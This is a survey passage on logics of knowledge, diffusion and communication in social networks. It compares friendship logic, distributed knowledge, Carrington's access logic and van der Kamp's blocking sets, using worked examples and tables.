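Models now combine the same few ideas in many ways, and one line of work lets influence and friendship change together. In Baccini and Christoff's model, agents form a new link if they have enough in common, and adopt features by the threshold rule. Making these two changes one after the other doesn't always give the same result as making them at once. Suppose Bill sings and plays chess, Anne only plays chess, Cath does neither, and none of them dances. At first, the only influence is Bill's on Anne. People link up if they agree on at least two of the three activities, and take up an activity if at least two thirds of those who influence them do it.

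| What happens | Does Anne start singing? | Do Anne and Cath link up? |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes at once | yes | yes |
| Influence first, then links | yes | no, because they now agree only about dancing |
| Links first, then influence | no, because Cath now influences her too | yes |

Repeating the separate steps doesn't help. *Dynamic Logics of Diffusion and Link Changes on Social Networks* (Baccini, Christoff and Verbrugge, 2025) extends this approach to agents who can also abandon features and break off ties.

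Other researchers have looked for smaller models of what people think about one another. If ten people each have one of two opinions, an ordinary model needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, each with ten opinions. Van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Unbelievably Complex*, list each person's possible opinions only once, which takes 20 entries, and record which of them each person considers possible. This works if everyone knows the network and people's opinions are independent. However, a person in such a model can believe "Bill sings or Cath sings" only by believing one or the other, so the model can't describe somebody who has learned that one of her two friends is a spy but not which.

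Van Ditmarsch and colleagues' logic is about belief, which can be false or missing. In their example, Charles is secretly conservative but has convinced Bob that he is progressive. Alice has heard contradictory things about Charles and has stopped forming beliefs about his vote, but she still correctly believes that Bob thinks Charles is progressive. The logic does not yet include communication or influence, though they note that the social relation could stand for either.

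In Li and Yan's *Logics of Filter Bubbles* (2026), users' attitudes change because of what a platform shows them, not because of their friends. The platform sends different content to different users, who need not know each other. A group is a bubble if its members' attitudes are all close together and far from everyone else's. In one example, six users have attitudes to three issues. The first three users aren't a bubble initially because two of them differ on two issues. After the platform's update, those three agree on every issue and differ from the other three on every issue. The logic can express that the update created the bubble, but it has no operator for what the users know and doesn't model uncertainty about who received what.

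Other work applies these tools to markets. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) uses logic to study auctions where news of the sale spreads through a network.

Most of these results are theorems about invented networks, and few have been tested against data. Christoff and Hansen's *A logic for diffusion in social networks* (2015) applies its framework to documented cases, including, by Christoff's account, the spread of microfinance in villages. But expressing a known case in a logic is a weaker test than predicting how something will spread. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes logical work on belief in social networks as philosophically careful but "almost never calibrated against measured diffusion".

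## What can each kind of model say that the other cannot?

Communication graphs and models of social relations both consist of agents and links, and people use both to work out who can find out what. The two kinds of model usually differ in five ways.

| | Communication graph | Social relation |
|---|---|---|
| What does a link mean? | One agent can read another. | Two people are friends. |
| Does it have a direction? | yes | usually not |
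| Who knows the network? | usually everyone | People may be unsure who is friends with whom. |
| How do formulas pick out a group? | by a list of names | by a description, such as "my friends" |
| Does the model include transmission? | yes, as readings or rounds | only if one adds announcements |

Many of these differences are just modelling choices. Ruan and Thielscher's social network has one-way links, Roelofsen's agents may be unsure which channels exist, and Seligman and colleagues added announcements to friendship logic.

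It is harder to connect distributed knowledge, which is used to combine what several people know, with friendship logic, which is used to describe a group without listing its members.

### Knowledge that no friend has

If Anne and Bill are Cath's friends in the original story, then ⟨F\*⟩Kq ("someone connected to me knows q") is false of Cath, although she would learn q by reading both of them.

Models of how things spread often assume that people acquire something only from neighbours who already have it. In *The Epistemic Logic of Full Communication and Social Networks*, van der Kamp (2021) points out that this assumption suits viruses and opinions but not knowledge, because someone can learn a fact from neighbours who don't know it.

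Friendship logic can describe this particular case. The formula ⟨F⟩Kp ∧ ⟨F⟩K(p → q) means "I have a friend who knows p, and I have a friend who knows that p implies q". It is true of Cath, and it guarantees that she could work out q. But the formula covers only one of many ways in which friends' combined information might imply q.

No formula of friendship logic means "I would know that the coins match if I pooled my friends' information". In the earlier example, the two coins match, and Anne and Bill have each seen one but have no words for heads or tails. In a second case, the coins match but nobody has looked at either. In every possible world of both cases, Anne, Bill and Cath each consider it possible that the coins match and possible that they don't. If the friendships are also the same, every formula of friendship logic is true of the same people in both cases. But Cath could find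 out whether the coins match by pooling her friends' information in the first case but not in the second, so no formula can express this. Announcements don't help, because friends can announce only what they can put into a formula.

### A group whose members vary

The second test is the sentence "each of my friends knows that she is in danger". In friendship logic this is written FKd, where d means "I am in danger". Suppose Anne has exactly one friend, who is in danger and knows it. Bill doesn't know whether the friend is Cath or Dana.

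| World | Anne's only friend | Each of Anne's friends knows that she is in danger. | Cath knows that Cath is in danger. | Dana knows that Dana is in danger. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Cath | true | true | false |
| 2 | Dana | true | false | true |

Bill knows the statement in the third column because it is true in both worlds, but he knows neither of the statements to its right. An operator for a fixed list therefore can't express what he knows. A list with only Cath is wrong in world 2, a list with only Dana is wrong in world 1, and a list with both is wrong in both worlds.

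The word "she" causes a separate problem. The operator E_G attributes knowledge of the same statement to everyone in G, but each friend has to know a different one, that she *herself* is in danger.

If there are finitely many people and all of them have names, adding basic statements about who is friends with whom avoids both problems. The sentence then becomes "if Cath is Anne's friend, Cath knows that Cath is in danger, and if Dana is Anne's friend, Dana knows that Dana is in danger", with a similar clause for every other person who might be Anne's friend. Van der Kamp calls such statements the simplest way to put a network into a logic, and notes that an operator for "my friends" is more expressive when the network is infinite. In a finite network, the operator mainly saves one from writing a new list of clauses for each speaker. The coin example is a more serious obstacle, because no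 combination of friendship-logic formulas, however long, is enough for it.

### Naming a group by description

Another solution is to let the operator for "everyone knows" take a description. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) develops a logic by Grove and Halpern in which a name n can refer to different people in different worlds. E_n φ means that everyone named n knows φ, and S_n φ means that someone named n does.

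If n is "Anne's friends" and φ is "one of Anne's friends is in danger", then Bill knows E_n φ. This solves the problem of the varying list but not that of "she". If Anne had two friends in danger, each might know only that the other was in danger, and E_n φ would still be true. One would also need a separate name for each person's group of friends, whereas "my friends" adjusts to the speaker.

Descriptions have odd consequences. Bílková and colleagues use the names "Trump supporters" and "trolls" as examples. In a world without trolls, every troll knows that Trump was impeached, and every troll knows that he wasn't, since there is no troll to make either statement false. In another world, some troll knows that Trump lost the election, but no troll knows that some troll knows it, because the only person who could know this isn't sure they are a troll.

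Unlike ordinary epistemic logic, this logic can't express "Anne knows φ", because no formula can distinguish two people who have the same names. It has complete axioms for common and distributed knowledge in named groups. Something can be common knowledge among "Trump supporters" without being common knowledge between the two people who are in fact the only supporters, as with Peggy's friends in the earlier gossip example.

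Later logics build complex descriptions from simpler ones. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) covers groups such as "doctors and pharmacists" or "parents of teenagers". It takes these descriptions *de re*, as referring to the people who actually fit them. *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups* (Bílková and Sedlár, 2023) gives a general framework that includes several earlier logics as special cases.

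### What an agent could look up

*Learning and Knowledge in Social Networks* (Carrington, 2013) combines pooling and description. Its motivating example is two children who know the same things before a test, but one sits next to a clever friend and can see the friend's answers. No statement about what either child knows explains why that one will do better.

In Carrington's Epistemic Access Logic, aEb means that a can read b. Edges have a direction and can vary from world to world. All agents know whom they can read, but not who can read them. All of them can read themselves. A new operator, K′_a, stands for what a *potentially* knows:

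K′_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world v such that w ~b v for every agent b whom a can read at w.

So K′_a is distributed knowledge among the agents whom a can read, and this group can differ from world to world. If Cath can read Anne and Bill, K′_Cath q is true, although none of the three knows q. Ågotnes and Wáng imagined a third party when they interpreted distributed knowledge, and here that third party is one of the agents.

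The assumption that agents know whom they can read ensures that the pooled relation is an indistinguishability relation. Without it, agent a might have more sources in w than in v. The sources in w might be able to tell w from v when the ones in v can't, so the pooled relation could link v to w but not w to v.

Carrington's first example has five people whose computers hold everything they know. Some of them have the password to another's computer.

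| Person | Can read | Knows | Potentially knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | Dana | r | r, s |
| Bill | Dana | s | r, s |
| Cath | Dana and Ed | nothing | r, s, t |
| Dana | nobody else | r, s | r, s |
| Ed | nobody else | t | t |

Cath knows the least but could find out the most. Dana knows more than anyone else but can't learn anything new.

Carrington calls one agent "at least as connected" as another if the first can read everyone the second can read, and claims that Cath is at least as connected as Anne. This doesn't follow from the definition, because Anne can read herself and Cath can't read Anne. Cath potentially knows everything Anne does only because Dana already knows r. If Anne learned something that Dana didn't know, Cath would have no access to it. Being at least as connected is therefore different from Baltag and Smets' epistemic superiority, which compares what agents know,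 not whom they can read.

The logic has a complete set of axioms. K_a and K′_a each obey the usual axioms for knowledge, and the remaining axioms relate them to the edges. For example, if a can read b and b knows φ, then a potentially knows φ. To prove completeness, Carrington treats each K′_a as the knowledge of an extra, imaginary agent, then rearranges the worlds into a tree so that this agent's relation equals the intersection of the relations of a's sources.

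"Potentially knows" can be misleading in two ways. As with distributed knowledge, what an agent potentially knows can include Moore sentences that the agent can never actually know. Agents also needn't know which questions they could answer by reading others. Carrington points out that people looking something up usually do know this, as when they reach for a phone book knowing that the number is in it. One could require agents to have such knowledge, but the completeness proof doesn't cover that condition.

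### More than one step away

The iterated version of the logic has an operator K^n_a for what a would know by pooling the information of everyone within n steps. K^0_a is ordinary knowledge, and K^1_a is K′_a. In Carrington's second example, three contributors can each read a hub, the hub can read all of them, and a hacker can read the hub.

| Agent | Knows | Potentially knows within one step | Potentially knows within two steps |
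|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | nothing | r, s, t | r, s, t |
| First contributor | r | r | r, s, t |
| Second contributor | s | s | r, s, t |
| Third contributor | t | t | r, s, t |
| Hacker | nothing | nothing | r, s, t |

The hub contributes no information of its own, but the contributors can learn from one another only through it. It is also the hacker's best target. A hacker who could read only a contributor would need three steps to reach everything.

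Steps correspond to rounds in which all agents read everyone they can:

[READ]K^n_a φ ↔ K^(n+1)_a [READ]φ

In words, agent a could find something out within n steps *after* a round exactly when a could find out beforehand, within n + 1 steps, that it will be true after the round. With this law and a few simpler ones, the iterated logic is also complete. Everybody knows when a round takes place, as with Baltag and Smets's reading maps, but who reads whom no longer has to be common knowledge. For example, the hub doesn't find out that the hacker is reading it.

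Carrington also sketched a version in which agents can ask one another only about particular formulas. The agent asked replies that it knows the formula is true, knows it is false, or doesn't know. In the original story, Anne can learn q by asking Bill about q, even though he doesn't know it, because if p were true and q false, he would know that q was false. Cath can't learn q by asking both of them about q, but she can by asking Anne about p and Bill about q. An agent may therefore need to ask about formulas other than the one it wants to learn. Carrington left open whether the axioms for this version are complete.

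The most direct attempt to combine the two kinds of model adds K^n to friendship logic, so that K^1 φ means "I would know φ if I pooled my friends' information with mine". This is what the coin example requires. Carrington conjectured that the axioms for the combined logic are sound and complete for friendship models, but as stated they can't all be sound, because one of them implies that people always know who their friends are, which the models don't require.

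The word "I" also causes a problem. In access logic, I potentially know whatever my sources know, but this fails in friendship logic. In the earlier spy story, Bella's friend Erik knows "I am a spy", but Bella can't learn "I am a spy" from him because it is false of her. An axiom about passing on knowledge would have to apply only to statements that don't depend on who is speaking.

### Who can block knowledge?

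If information has to travel through other people, some of them may be able to stop it. Carrington extended Pacuit and Parikh's logic with an operator for what a group can bring about by choosing what to send. The extended logic can express, for example, that Cathy can make sure Darren and Eric never find something out.

Van der Kamp studies such positions in more detail, using a logic in which a link from a to b means that a listens to b. In each round, some agents tell everyone who listens to them all they know. The network is the same in every world, so it is common knowledge. The law for what a group will know after a round is the same as for reading maps, except that the network determines who reads whom. The logic has a complete set of axioms.

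A blocking set is a group of people who can keep information from getting from some senders to some receivers by staying silent, whatever everyone else does. Suppose Dana listens to Cath and Ed, Cath listens to Anne and Bill, and Ed listens only to Bill. As before, Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and the others know neither.

| Who stays silent | Whose information can reach Dana | Does Dana learn q? |
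|---|---|---|
| nobody | Anne's and Bill's | yes, after two rounds |
| Ed | Anne's and Bill's | yes, after two rounds |
| Cath | Bill's | no |
| Cath and Ed | neither | no |

Cath can't block Bill's information, but she can stop Dana from learning q, because Dana needs Anne's information too. Van der Kamp distinguishes six types of blocking set, according to which senders they cut off from which receivers. The weakest type cuts off at least one sender from at least one receiver. Whether this stops somebody from learning φ depends on how knowledge of φ is distributed. It certainly does if removing any one sender would leave the people still communicating without distributed knowledge that φ will be true. This condition holds for q, which requires information from both Anne and Bill. It doesn't hold for "if p then q", which Bill knows on his own and which reaches Dana through Ed.

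Cath still learns q herself because she keeps listening. A stubborn person in a threshold model, by contrast, stops a habit from spreading by not adopting it.

Sometimes a group's silence only delays the spread of information. If Bill also listened to Anne, her information could travel through Bill and Ed, and Dana would learn q after three rounds instead of two. Van der Kamp calls such groups delaying sets.

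The people in between may not know the fact they help someone learn. Suppose Cath listens only to Anne, and Ed only to Bill. Dana then learns p from Cath and that p implies q from Ed, so she works out q, which Cath and Ed never know. Either of them could have prevented this by staying silent, but someone trying to find who could block q would miss them both by checking only which of Dana's friends knew q.

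### When can a friendship stand in for a channel?

Facebook friendships can reasonably be treated as channels. As Carrington notes, once two users confirm that they are friends, each can see all the information the other has listed. More generally, a friendship is a reasonable substitute for a channel if information about the topic flows both ways and both friends can be expected to share it and pay attention.

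Social ties often can't be treated as communication channels. Van der Kamp points out that newspapers and television inform people who have no mutual contact with them, that information in a lecture mostly flows from teacher to student even if the two are friends, and that people in a conversation may not listen or may doubt what they hear. Other social ties don't require any contact. In Smets and Velázquez-Quesada's *How to Make Friends*, people form groups because their behaviour or opinions are similar, and two people can be similar without ever speaking.

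A network of friendships can differ from the network of channels through which information flows, and the conclusions it supports depend on how. If information flows only between friends, but some friends don't share it, then a fact can't reach someone who has no chain of friendships to its source, and it might be unable to reach someone who has one. If all friends share what they know, but people also read newspapers, then a fact can reach anyone who has such a chain, and it might also reach people who don't. If some friends don't share information and people also read newspapers, the friendships alone don't show whether a fact can reach someone.

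Ignoring the direction of a link can also hide a blocking position. Suppose that in the network where Cath can block q, Anne and Bill are friends, but Anne listens to Bill and he doesn't listen to her. If their friendship were treated as a two-way channel, p would seem able to bypass Cath through Bill and Ed. But Bill never hears p, so Cath can still keep Dana from learning q.

Even when friends share everything, what they know about each other's knowledge depends not only on their friendship but also on whether they share openly, as at a meeting, or read each other's information unnoticed.
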